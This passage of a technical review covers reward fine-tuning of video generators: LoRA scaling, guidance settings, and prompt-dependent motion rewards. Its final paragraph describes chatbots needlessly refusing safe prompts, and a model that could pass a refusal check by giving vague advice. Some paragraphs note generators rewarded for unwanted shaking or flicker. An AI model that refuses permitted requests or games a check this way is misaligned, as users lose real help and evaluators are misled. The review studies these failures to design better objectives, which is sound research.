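Scaling the fine-tuning change by a factor α is easy with LoRA, which stores the change in small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Meituan used LoRA for reward training, as did Choi and colleagues, but neither adopted it to recover motion. A smaller α should bring back some of the original movement, but the original defects may return with it, and the effect may not be proportional to α. Developers would have to measure activity and defects at several values of α. Merging the original and fine-tuned models also can't supply motion that neither can produce.

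Inference-time correction changes how the model generates or selects each output without changing its weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for chatbots, trading off reward against cost during decoding instead of training. The simplest version samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. How well this works depends on what the model still produces. Eight samples almost always include a moving clip if 54% of a generator's clips move, but the chance falls to about 20% if only 2.8% do, as after Choi and colleagues' first mixture. Even that 20% assumes that every prompt is equally likely to give a moving clip.

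Other generation settings can have large and inconsistent effects. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt during generation, raised dynamic degree from 54.2 to 65.3 in the original Wan2.1 but lowered it from 64.6 to 48.0 in SkyReels. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore need to use the same guidance setting, or a difference in settings could look like an effect of training.

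### Judging activity against the prompt

In the juggler example, the shaking clip could win only if the objective paid for motion that the prompt didn't need. This suggests a design rule: reward activity only up to what the prompt requires, and charge for a clear excess. In symbols,

R = −c·D − s·max(0, m(x) − a) − t·max(0, a − M(x)),

where m(x) and M(x) are the least and most activity that suit prompt x. For a still lake, both are close to zero. A single bonus can't do this, since the break-even amount differs between prompts.

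Su and colleagues found that using a real clip's score as the target preserved motion. This supports the rule, but the average reward loss was much smaller than with a fixed target (0.04 compared with 0.33), so the reward pushed the generator less, and some of the motion may have survived because the model changed less. When the generator also had to match the real clip's features, its imaging quality fell. Su and colleagues think the generator was picking up the look of the low-resolution training footage. A reference clip can therefore bring in unwanted qualities along with the right amount of motion.

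The reward has to measure whether the requested action takes place. Including a text-alignment score isn't enough, since all three of Choi and colleagues' mixtures had one and the videos still froze in two of them. Their successful motion term used the same threshold for every prompt. That can work when most prompts call for movement, but on a prompt for a still lake it would reward drifting water or flicker until the clip reached the threshold. Running their generator on still scenes would show whether it had learned to add unwanted motion.

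For chatbots, meeting a prompt's requirement is partly a yes-or-no choice between answering and refusing. Kim and Kumar rewarded helpfulness only on harmless prompts and mixed these with harmful ones in training to keep the model from refusing everything. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires the probability of refusal to be high on each unsafe prompt and low on each safe one. Unlike a limit on the average, this doesn't let a good answer to one safe prompt make up for a needless refusal of another. But its test detects refusals only by their opening phrases, so a model could pass by giving vague advice instead of refusing.
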